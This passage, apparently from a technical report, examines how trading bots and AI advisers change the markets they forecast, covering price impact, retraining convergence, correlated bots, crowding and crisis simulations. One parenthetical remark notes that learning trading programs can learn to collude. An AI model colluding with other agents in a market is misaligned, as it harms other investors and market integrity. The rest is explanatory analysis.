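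The coin tosses vary only this bot's orders, while everyone else's adoption of its signal stays at its current level. Even a perfect measurement of this bot's impact therefore leaves out what would happen if a thousand other firms started using the same signal.

An experiment that finds an effect is more informative than one that finds none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on a platform's power over its users. If a search engine swaps its top two results and clicks change a lot, the engine has at least that much power over its users. The power may still be large even if a small experiment finds no effect.

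### Tests in which prices can't react

A *backtest* runs a strategy over recorded prices, and *paper trading* runs it on live prices without sending orders. Paper trading prevents a designer from tuning the strategy to prices that are already known, but neither test can measure β because no order reaches the market.

A backtest can subtract an estimate of trading costs. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to trade. Of the 14 studies where costs were relevant, seven reported nothing about them and none gave a full account. The reviewers picked the studies by hand, so these counts don't describe the whole field. One study deducted a flat 5 bp per trade. In the worked example, the average cost of impact ranges from 0.4 bp for the smallest order to 42 bp for the largest, so a flat 5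 bp would overstate the cost of the smallest order and greatly understate the cost of the largest.

Assumptions about costs and delays can also change which strategy looks best. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) ran twelve strategies on identical artificial prices, first with perfect order filling and then with delays and costs. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.82 in calm markets and 0.21 in volatile ones, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, though the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped. Price impact explains almost none of the change in rankings, because the accounts held $100,000, the modelled impact was well below 1 bp, and the price paths never changed. A change in ranking after deployment is therefore not enough to show an induced shift.

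Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, added large orders to a replay of real ones. After an added purchase, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. This was more or less inevitable because the later orders came from people who had never seen the purchase. In a simulation where 100 simple artificial traders could respond, the price settled at a new level. Balch and colleagues could not establish which result was more realistic, because nobody can observe the same real market both with and without an order.

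### Simulated markets

A simulator lets researchers compare the same trading day with and without a large order. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes one in which the exchange and its traders are separate programs, and both runs can use the same random numbers. In a test with 100 background traders, larger added orders had larger effects on the price.

A simulator's results depend on how its designers programmed the background traders. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) notes that one standard model has no proper mechanism for price impact beyond the change in waiting orders. The paper adds a rule that makes prices rise more and more slowly during a large buy order and partly fall back afterwards. A firm can use such a simulator to explore the consequences of an assumed price impact, but not to check whether the assumption is correct.

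Neural networks that learn to generate orders, without anyone programming their reactions by hand, can produce convincing order flow and still be badly wrong about how price impact grows with order size. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted large orders, each split into 100 pieces, into markets generated by five such networks. The orders moved prices, but the impact grew with exponents between 0.63 and 1.21 instead of about 0.5, and it didn't fade afterwards. If order size increased 10,000-fold, an exponent of 0.5 would multiply impact by 100, 0.63 by about 330, and 1.21 by about 69,000.

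### Experiments in real markets

Some firms do randomise real trades. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, analysed experiments at AHL Partners, a quantitative trading firm whose orders can be as large as $20 million of gold futures in a day. The firm randomly assigned orders within a certain size range to human traders or algorithms to see which got better prices. This is *randomised exposure* on a large scale, but because every order went ahead, the experiment doesn't compare trading with not trading.

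One order can also affect the next. *Unifying regression-based and design-based causal inference in time-series experiments* (2025) reanalysed the AHL data and found delayed effects in some markets but not in others. Where these effects occur, orders aren't independent, and the simple sample-size formula gives too small a sample.

To get more out of small experiments, Webster and Westray (2025) propose in *Getting More for Less* that a firm fit its impact model to all its ordinary trades, which are plentiful but biased, and use randomised trades only to decide how strongly to restrain the fit. Westray explains in *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models*, on Risk.net, that the best strength of restraint is more stable than the impact estimates, so finding it takes less experimental data. This makes a trial cheaper, but the firm would still have to extrapolate to larger orders.

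In a *staggered release*, a developer adds users or capital in steps and measures the outcome after each one. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) shows how to estimate the effect of full adoption after treating only a small random group, provided that the effect on any one person depends on combinations of at most b other people's treatments. The price of this is noise. According to *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024), the variance is of order

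d² × b^(2b+2) / (n × p^(2b))

where n is the number of people, p the share treated and d the number of others who can affect each person. Treating 1% instead of 10% multiplies this by 100 if b is 1 and by 10,000 if b is 2. Markets are an especially bad case, because all traders share one price. That makes d about as large as n, and adding more traders no longer reduces the noise.

### Estimates without randomisation

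A trading firm would prefer to estimate how its forecasts affect the market from the records it already has of its own trades. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that in general this doesn't work if the forecast is a fixed function of the inputs. The same inputs always lead to the same forecast, so the records never show what would have happened after a different one.

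They also identify three exceptions. The first is random variation in the forecasts. The second is a forecast that comes in steps. If the bot buys only when it expects at least 10 bp, hours with raw forecasts of 9.9 bp and 10.1 bp are nearly identical, except that the bot buys only in the second. The third is a forecasting formula much more complex than the direct relation between inputs and outcomes, which makes the formula and the relation easier to separate. All three require a record of the forecasts and assume that the forecasts don't change the inputs, which is false for a bot that uses recent prices as an input.

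*Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) tests estimates of price impact in an artificial market where hidden information drives both orders and prices. An ordinary regression overstated the impact by up to 68%. A neural network trained on many artificial markets of this kind did better when the hidden information was strong. In the ABIDES simulator, it predicted an average impact of 0.38 standard deviations, against a measured 0.28 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.50). Thumm and Chen state that observed data alone can't identify the effect, and that the network also relies on what it learned from its artificial markets. On real trades, they could show only that its predictions were consistent with price impact.

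Other methods make different assumptions. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) starts from an order book in which a large order took place and simulates how the book might have evolved without it, so the accuracy of the result depends on the model of the order book. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) estimates an online platform's effect on its users from their repeated interactions. This requires users' behaviour to vary for reasons other than the platform, and the platform's algorithm to respond strongly enough to that variation.

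### The argument from small tests to wide deployment

These results support a general argument about the safety of AI systems:

1. The developers tested the model in an environment where few people or machines acted on its outputs.
2. Wide deployment creates a different environment.
3. Tests in the first environment say little about the model's behaviour in the second.

If all three are true, passing the tests is weak evidence that wide deployment is safe. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues make a similar argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026). They call the difference in performance the "train-test-deploy gap" and stress that a benchmark "does not respond when the system improves".

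Backtests satisfy the first premise by design. The premise holds less well for an update to a model already in wide use, because the data then include the effects of a similar model at a similar scale. In a simple linear setting, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the extra error from switching models grows with the square of the difference between their predictions. Much of the evidence about the old model can therefore apply to an update that changes few predictions.

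The second premise depends on scale. If the model's footprint is small, Schmitt's bound implies that the feedback gap is small too, and the argument fails. Trivedi and colleagues accept that the gap may stay within bounds for weak systems, but expect it to grow with capability, because a system that exploits patterns more aggressively gives others more reason to adapt. They offer reasoning for this but no measurements. In trading, capability matters mainly if it attracts money or imitators. A developer may truthfully report a small footprint and still be one of thousands whose bots trade on the same signal.

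The third premise is too strong. Small tests can reveal coding errors and show how the model responds to given inputs, and studies of price impact allow a rough forecast of how a large order will move the price. A staged release provides much better evidence. Orders can grow from $10,000 to $100 million in fourteen steps, each at most doubling their size. Doubling an order multiplies its impact by 1.4 if impact grows with the square root of order size, or by 2 if it grows in proportion to size. Over the whole jump, those factors would be 100 and 10,000. Impact also becomes easier to measure as the orders grow.

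The argument that past data and small trials miss a model's effect on its environment fails for a staged release if the effects grow smoothly, appear before the next step begins, and disappear when the developer scales back. A staged release works less well if harm starts suddenly at some threshold, or if other firms expand at the same time, since no single developer controls the total. The argument is strongest against a developer who goes straight from a small test to full scale. A developer who expands in stages could also retrain the model after each step, but the new data would contain the effects of the previous version.

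## What happens when the model is retrained on data it has changed

When a model's forecasts get worse after deployment, its developers usually retrain it on new data. This works well against an external shift such as the first snow of winter. An induced shift is harder to correct, because people act on the retrained model's forecasts and the data change again. Perdomo and colleagues describe the usual view of retraining as a "cat and mouse game of chasing a moving target", and they worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

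They call D(θ), the rule that pairs each model with the data it causes, the *distribution map*. The error that matters after deployment is the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where the data z come from D(θ)

This is the deployment risk of the previous section with the adoption share held fixed. Retraining doesn't minimise it directly. In each round, the developer collects the data that the current model θₜ produced and picks the model that would have had the lowest error on them:

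θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θₜ)

The developer treats the data as fixed while choosing θₜ₊₁, although deploying θₜ₊₁ will change them.

### One market at three adoption shares

Suppose a price pattern comes before an average rise of 10 bp when nobody trades on it. Traders who follow a bot's forecast use up part of the rise, as in Schmitt's example, so that at adoption share m

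average outcome = 10 − 1.5 × m × forecast

After each round, the developer sets the new forecast to the last average outcome.

| Forecast (bp) | m = 0.1 | m = 0.6 | m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 retraining | 8.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| After 2 | 8.73 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| After 3 | 8.69 | 1.8 | −4.9 |
| After 4 | 8.70 | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| Forecast that would come true | 8.70 | 5.26 | 4.55 |

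At m = 0.8, the followers of the first forecast buy so much that the price falls by 2 bp over the forecast period. The retrained bot therefore predicts a fall, its followers sell, and the price rises by 12.4 bp. Although each new forecast fits the previous round's data perfectly, the forecast error grows every round.

Each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from the value in the last row of the table by −1.5m. At m = 0.1, two retrainings bring the forecast within 0.1 bp of that value. At m = 0.6, it takes 37 retrainings, and at m = 0.8, the distance grows by a fifth each time. The boundary between settling and moving further away is m = 2/3, where the forecast alternates between 10 and 0 forever.

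These numbers are illustrative. With a value below 1 instead of 1.5, the forecasts would settle even at full adoption. In a real market, other traders would probably bet against such predictable swings.

The last row bears on Morgenstern's argument that economic forecasts are self-defeating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied by showing that some forecast will come true even after people react to it, if the outcome is bounded and changes continuously with the forecast. At m = 0.8 that forecast is 4.55 bp, but retraining moves the model's forecast away from it.

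### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues' condition for retraining to settle uses three numbers. (Their symbols ε, β and γ had other meanings in the previous section.) The first is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, ε, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

W is the "earth mover's distance", the average distance that probability would have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The second number, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The third, γ, is the least that the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. A loss with γ above zero is *strongly convex*, so it has a single minimum.

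Retraining converges to a single model if

ε < γ/β

Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. That changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before, and each round leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to the final model. In the price example, squared error gives γ = β = 2, and adoption affects the result only through the sensitivity of the data, ε = 1.5m. The condition becomes 1.5m < 1, or m < 2/3, which is the same dividing line as before.

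If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a linear loss, which has no curvature, where the model jumps between two extremes forever, however small ε is. In another of their examples, an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half. Retraining then produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and every forecast is wrong. Trading has similar thresholds, since many bots buy only when the forecast exceeds their costs.

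But retraining can also converge without meeting the condition, which is designed to guarantee convergence even in the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues tested this with the credit records of 18,357 people. Simulated applicants changed three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. A gentler method, which moves the model one small step towards the new best fit each round, also converged for weak responses, even though none of the tested sensitivities met that method's condition.

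Smaller steps can also stabilize the price example. If the developer moves the forecast only halfway to the last average, then at m = 0.8 the forecast goes 10, 4, 4.6, 4.54 and settles. This works because the full step overshoots. If followers' buying instead made the later rise larger, say 10 + 1.2 × forecast, the forecasts would keep growing, and half steps would only slow the growth.

Neural networks generally don't meet the strong convexity assumption, because their loss has many minima as a function of their parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes later work that measures sensitivity by how much the model's outputs change. The loss then has to be convex only in the outputs, which is a much easier condition to meet. Focusing on outputs is also more realistic for trading, where other people respond to a bot's orders and never see its parameters.

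### Stable and optimal models

A model is *stable* if it is the best model for the data it causes, so retraining returns the same model. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, each judged on the data it causes. In the price example, the forecast in the last row is both, because trading on it shifts the average outcome but doesn't change the noise.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the two can differ. Put in market terms, suppose a signal points up or down each day. On an "up" day the model forecasts a rise with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, so a bolder forecast makes a rise more likely. "Down" days mirror this. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, they compare as follows:

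| | Forecast chance of a rise | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates but still has the lower error, because its exaggeration makes the outcome more certain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering* and distinguish it from *learning*, which means fitting the current data. A developer who only retrains doesn't deliberately steer, since they take the data as given in each round.

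Stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This bound allows a wide gap when the response is strong. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) warn that retraining can settle on a model far from the optimum, or even on the one with the highest performative risk.

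A developer can easily check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. To check whether it is optimal, the developer would need to know what data every other model would have caused. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict the model.

### The lender that causes defaults

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges high interest to people it predicts are likely to default. The high interest makes the loans harder to repay, so some borrowers default because of the prediction.

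Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of a group of applicants would default at the ordinary rate and 20% at the high rate, and that the bank charges the high rate whenever the forecast is above 15%. If the model forecasts 20%, the bank charges the high rate, 20% default, and retraining confirms the forecast. If the model forecasts 10%, the bank charges the ordinary rate, 10% default, and retraining confirms that forecast too. Both models are stable and look accurate. A bank that starts with the first will keep overcharging these people, and its records will contain nobody from the group who paid the ordinary rate.

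The 10% model also has the lower squared error, 0.09 against 0.16, so searching for the optimal model would help these applicants. With other numbers it could harm them, because performative risk measures only forecasting error. If the bank could also charge a rate so high that 95% of applicants defaulted, a forecast of 95% would have a squared error of only 0.05, and the optimal model would be the one under which nearly everyone defaults.

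As a partial solution, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* suggests forecasting the risk of default separately for each interest rate. The bank could then see that the high rate causes defaults, as long as it had charged similar people different rates. A trading bot could similarly forecast the price change separately for each order size. Separate forecasts don't help when applicants rearrange their finances to suit the model, which the survey describes as the harder problem.

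Retraining can also hide a risk, much as intensive care hid the danger of asthma in the pneumonia records. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that give extra care to discharged patients who a model predicts will return. If the care works, a retrained model may rate similar patients as low-risk.

### Slow responses and several models

In the original framework, the same model always leads to the same data, whatever came before it. Later work adds *memory*, so that the new distribution Qₜ also depends on the previous one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives a simple version:

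Qₜ = λ × Qₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) × D(θₜ)

Here λ is the share of the environment that hasn't yet responded to the new model. In the price example, λ = 0.5 has the same effect as moving the forecast halfway, so retraining converges at m = 0.8. But a developer who measures the result after one round sees only half of the eventual change. Drivers may adjust to a new route forecast within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adjust to a new credit model.

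The developer can also choose how often to release a new version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing one after every data point with collecting more data between releases. Frequent releases work well when the data depend only weakly on the model. If the dependence is strong, waiting leads to faster convergence but requires more data.

When several developers retrain at once, their forecasts can diverge even if each forecast would settle on its own. Suppose that eight firms, each with an adoption share of 0.1, trade on the price pattern above. If only one of them traded, its forecast would settle near 8.70 bp within a few rounds. If all eight start at 10 bp and retrain on the same day, their combined share is 0.8 and their forecasts diverge, as in the last column of the table. If they retrain one after another, each using data that already include the previous firm's change, the forecasts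 settle near 4.55 bp. In this example, stability depends on the timing of retraining as well as on the total adoption share.

Researchers have proved that simultaneous retraining converges if the data do not respond too strongly to all the models together. If the response is too strong, retraining can be chaotic, with tiny differences in the starting models leading to very different paths. Fybish and Susnjak write that competition can make the dynamics unstable, for example when financial institutions forecast the same market.

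### Learning the distribution map

A developer can try to learn how the data respond to the model and then calculate the best model, instead of retraining repeatedly. In the price example with m = 0.8, two deployments are enough to find the forecast that comes true, which ordinary retraining never reaches. A forecast of 10 leads to an average of −2, and a forecast of 8 leads to 0.4. A straight line through these points gives an average of 10 − 1.2 × forecast, which equals the forecast when the forecast is 10/2.2, or about 4.55.

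It was this easy because the response really was a straight line and the averages contained no noise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of this approach into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The other comes from assuming the wrong kind of formula, and more data won't remove it. The alternative is to search among models without assuming a formula, but this is extremely slow. With ten parameters, halving the error can take about 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times when fitting a formula. A rough formula may therefore be the better choice when data are scarce. But a line fitted at one adoption share doesn't show what happens at another, so the developer still has to extrapolate from small trials.

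### An application to market making

*Performative Market Making* (Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre, 2025) applies these ideas to market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the spread between the two prices. A market maker who has bought too many shares lowers both prices to attract buyers. Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov's standard 2008 formula gives the best midpoint r between the two prices, assuming the market price s moves at random.

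If most market makers use this formula, the assumption may fail. Kleitsikas and colleagues model the price as moving towards the common midpoint:

change in s = ε × (r − s) × time + random noise

Here ε is the strength of the pull. When market makers hold too many shares, they all set r below s and the price tends to drift down. A trader who knows this can sell first and buy back later. In simulations with 1,000 runs per setting, a strategy that anticipated the drift earned more than the standard one when ε was above about 4. The standard strategy did worse as ε rose.

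Kleitsikas and colleagues also derive a stable strategy, one that remains the best reply when everybody uses it. It moves the midpoint away from the market price by more than the standard formula does, by a factor of

(eˣ − 1)/x, where x = ε × the time left in the trading session

When x is 1, the factor is 1.7. But the simulated sessions lasted 10 units of time, so at ε = 4 the factor starts at about six quadrillion, and no market maker could quote the resulting prices. The derivation also assumes that market makers' holdings stay the same on average, which would be false with prices that extreme. A stable strategy exists in the equations, but the simulations didn't include it, so the paper doesn't show that anybody could use it.

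They warn that repeatedly working out a new best reply may not converge. In their simplest case, where market makers share a belief that the price will rise, their formulas imply that the process does converge. After n rounds, the gap between midpoint and price is xⁿ/(n + 1)! times its original size, which eventually approaches zero but may grow first. With x = 5, the gap reaches about five times its original size by the third round and doesn't fall below that original size until the ninth. A firm that watched only the first four rounds would reasonably conclude that the process was diverging.

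The model assumes a pull on the price without estimating it from market data or tying it to the amount of capital following the formula. It also doesn't cover what happens when several traders anticipate the drift and compete to exploit it.

### How little testing there has been on live systems

There is much more theory than evidence on this question. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), no known work has recorded a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data each one caused. Researchers usually start from a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond, as Perdomo and colleagues did with their credit records. Fybish and Susnjak found that many proposed methods had been tried only on theoretical models or synthetic data.

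There are practical reasons for this. A recorded map covers only the models that somebody deployed, and deploying a bad lending model to see what happens could hurt people. Each round may also take years. The few studies on real data mostly concern cases where the forecast changes the outcome but not the inputs, such as a system in Wisconsin that warns schools about pupils who may drop out.

Trading should be easier in one respect, because prices respond within minutes and a firm could retrain every day. But the noise that hides a small order's impact would also hide the market's response to a small change in the model, and outside events would keep changing the market between rounds of retraining. Nobody has measured the adoption share at which retraining would stop converging in a real market, or shown that any market has reached it.

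## Many bots that trade alike

Small bots have the combined effect of one large trader only if they trade in the same direction. If half buy while the other half sell, most of their orders cancel out.

The share of bots that use a given model doesn't show how often bots trade alike, because those bots may trade differently from one another, or much like bots that use other models.

### How small orders add up

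The *correlation* between two bots, ρ, is 1 if their orders always match and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Suppose each bot buys or sells $10,000 of the example stock every day, and over time buys as often as it sells. Two bots with a correlation of 0.5 then trade in the same direction on 75% of days, compared with 50% for unrelated bots.

For N bots that trade equal amounts, with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the *effective number of independent decision-makers* is

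N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The N bots typically leave the same imbalance between buying and selling as N_eff unrelated traders who split the same money equally. That imbalance, measured as a standard deviation, is the total money divided by √N_eff. For 10,000 bots with $100 million between them, the square-root law then gives the price impact in the last column:

| Correlation | Effective number | Typical net order | Price impact |
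|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $1 million | 6 bp |
| 0.01 | 99 | $10 million | 20 bp |
| 0.1 | 10 | $32 million | 36 bp |
| 0.5 | 2 | $71 million | 53 bp |
| 1 | 1 | $100 million | 63 bp |

A correlation of 0.01 means that two bots trade in the same direction on 50.5% of days. Nobody comparing two bots would notice this, but across 10,000 bots it makes the typical net order ten times as large as it would be if they traded independently. This is because 10,000 bots form about 50 million pairs, and each pair adds a little.

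When ρ is above zero, N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, 10,000 bots act like about two independent traders, and so would ten million. If the additional bots bring their own money, the typical net order grows roughly in proportion to the bots' total money, whereas doubling the number of unrelated bots raises it by only 41%.

### Why bots resemble each other

A stock has only one price history. Many developers train on it and subscribe to the same news services, so two teams that have never met can find the same pattern. They may also build on the same *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt for their own products.

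Buying models from different companies may not add much variety. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and compared the rest. What remained was more similar between more capable models, and having the same provider made no significant difference. Averaging over infinitely many such models would still leave about half of a single model's variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between models.

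That estimate comes from 21 overlapping pairs of models. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario. Averaging removes some of the randomness in single answers, so individual bots' answers are probably less alike than these averages.

In an experiment in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), language-model agents often disagreed. Simulated investors in a mutual fund could take a small, certain payoff early or wait for a possibly larger one. Each early withdrawal forced the fund to sell assets at a cost, which left less for those who waited. Some of the investors were *Q-learners*, programs that learn by trial and error which action pays best. They tended to move together and to withdraw too early, partly because waiting sometimes paid nothing and they learned to avoid it. (Learning programs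 can also learn to collude, but here their coordination hurt them.) The language-model agents stayed closer to the recommendations of economic theory, but some withdrew while others waited in the same situation, apparently because they had different expectations about what the others would do.

Traders that behave alike can also make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were language models. The researchers then showed every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors were five to seven times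 as large as in a market of traders who bought and sold at random.

Bots with different forecasts, or none at all, can share a rule for when to sell. For example, a leveraged exchange-traded fund that promises twice the market's daily return must hold $200 million of shares if it has $100 million of investors' money. If shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $20 million, leaving $80 million of investors' money and $180 million of shares. It must then sell $20 million of shares to get back to two to one. All funds with this rule sell on the same day. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent volatility in South Korea as evidence that such selling can amplify falls in share prices.

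### The decay of published strategies

Traders also copy each other's signals, and academic journals make this easy. This leads to *crowding*, where many traders hold similar positions because they follow similar signals. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 variables that researchers had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the period covered by the original studies, returns from trading on these variables were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

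The first drop can happen without copying. Researchers try many variables and tend to publish the ones that worked, some of which worked by luck. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that such luck can explain and attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned of the research. They get the second figure by subtraction, so it may include the effects of other changes around the time of publication. But returns fell most for the predictors that had looked most profitable, and held up better in risky stocks with little liquidity, where copying costs more. Both patterns fit the idea that copying used up the profit.

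McLean and Pontiff also found that once a predictor was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors. An investor who spreads money across many published strategies is therefore less diversified than the strategies' past returns suggest. In the formula, publication raises ρ, and a backtest on data from before publication would use the lower value.

### August 2007

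Decay reduces profits gradually, but crowding can also cause sudden losses. In the week of 6 August 2007, some quantitative hedge funds suffered unprecedented losses. These funds bought shares that their models favoured and *shorted* others, meaning they borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. Such a portfolio is meant to make money whether the overall market rises or falls.

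*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposed that one or more large portfolios of this type had been closed in a hurry, probably because a lender demanded cash or a firm wanted to cut its risk. To close its positions, a fund sells the shares it owns, which lowers their prices, and buys back the shares it has shorted, which raises theirs. Any other fund with the same positions loses on both sides, even without news about the companies. If those losses force the second fund to cut its positions too, its trades cause losses at a third fund that holds the same positions.

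Khandani and Lo didn't have the funds' trading records, so they tested the idea on simulated portfolios. In a later paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), they built the portfolios from five common valuation measures and found signs that funds had been closing such positions from July until the end of 2007. They also simulated a simple market maker on real transaction data, and it lost money during the week of the crisis. They concluded that two things had combined: funds had been cutting their positions since July, and market makers temporarily withdrew capital from 8 August. They also dated two bursts of selling, one on 1 August from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. They call these conclusions conjectures.

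A fund could not have seen this risk in its own backtest, because past prices don't show who else holds the same shares. The funds had chosen similar portfolios, and they also came under pressure to shrink them at the same time.

### A simulation of AI investment advisers

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which those two kinds of similarity can vary separately. AI agents invest many clients' savings in 20 large US stocks and cash. The stocks' underlying returns come from reshuffled blocks of real data covering 8,312 days from 1990 to 2022. The agents' orders then move prices according to a version of the square-root law, in which impact fades by about 5% a day.

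Each agent assesses the stocks, and many also follow automatic risk rules. Half use a *volatility target*, which reduces the client's shareholdings when measured volatility rises. Three in ten use a *drawdown rule*, which halves the client's exposure to shares after a loss of more than 15% from the peak. The agents check these rules every day and trade immediately. They also update their stock choices more often after large market moves, because that is when clients open the app.

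The correlation between two clients' views is

ρ = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)

Here h is the share of a view that is specific to the client, which Kohli sets at 0.4. c is the share of the AI model's contribution that is common to all models, and its value of 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues. H is the chance that two random clients have the same provider. It is 0.66 if the market for AI advice looks like the market for chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of usage. The correlation is then 0.49, so however many clients there are, their views are only as varied as those of about 2.0 independent investors. This effective number would be 2.7 with the provider shares found among business customers, and 3.5 if no two clients shared a provider.

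Chatbot usage is only a rough guide to which models will manage money, and the result depends heavily on h. If 80% of each view were personal, the same formula would give about six independent investors.

Kohli measures danger by how far the agents push down the share index over five days. The *tail loss* is the fall that is exceeded in only the worst 1% of periods. It was 62 basis points (0.62%) when agents managed 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. The tail loss is estimated to grow with the fraction of the market that agents manage, raised to the power 0.47, which is close to a square root. This would be expected if the agents' net orders grow in proportion to the money they manage and price impact grows with the square root of those orders.

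To test the effect of speed, Kohli compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The fast agents caused tail losses 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. This danger barely showed in the index's ordinary annual volatility, which was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

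To see what such agents might do in a crisis, Kohli replayed seven real crises and added agents that managed 10% of the market. A negative number in the last column means the market's lowest point was higher with the agents than without them.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Extra fall with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge-fund crisis | 25.3% | 253 bp |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | 109 bp |
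| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 bp |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 178 bp |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | 88 bp |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 858 bp |
| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | −15 bp |

The agents deepened the fast crash of 2020 from a fall of about 40% to one of about 48%. In the slow declines of 2008 and 2022, they sold early and bought back when volatility eased, before the market reached its low. The estimated effects for 2018 and 2022 are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

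These replays assume that the recorded prices contain no automated selling, although funds with volatility targets already existed in 2020. The simulation also leaves out bargain hunters, who might buy what the agents sell, and fast traders, who might sell ahead of the agents. Bargain hunters would make the falls smaller, and fast traders could make them larger.

### Which changes reduced the selling

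Kohli then changed one feature of the agents' design at a time. Each comparison used the same clients and underlying returns, and the agents managed 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules between clients | −52% |
| Cap the agents' trading on days when they trade heavily | −35% |
| All three together | −63% |
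| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | 0% |
| Make 80% of each view personal | +6% |

The cap, which Kohli calls a *participation breaker*, takes effect when the agents' orders exceed 20% of a day's trading volume and then limits them to 10%. It was active on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two changes, because there was less simultaneous selling.

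Varying the settings worked best for volatility targets, where it reduced the tail loss by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. A general rise in volatility affects all agents at once however slowly they trade, but agents with different settings react at different times and by different amounts. For drawdown rules, slower trading reduced the tail loss by 34%, while varying the settings made no clear difference, perhaps because clients with different portfolios already reach the 15% limit on different days.

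The combined measures reduced the tail loss by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients. Their effect in a particular crisis is less certain. In the 2020 replay, they lowered the extra fall from 858 bp to 252 bp, with a margin of error of 263 bp.

### Similar models or synchronised rules

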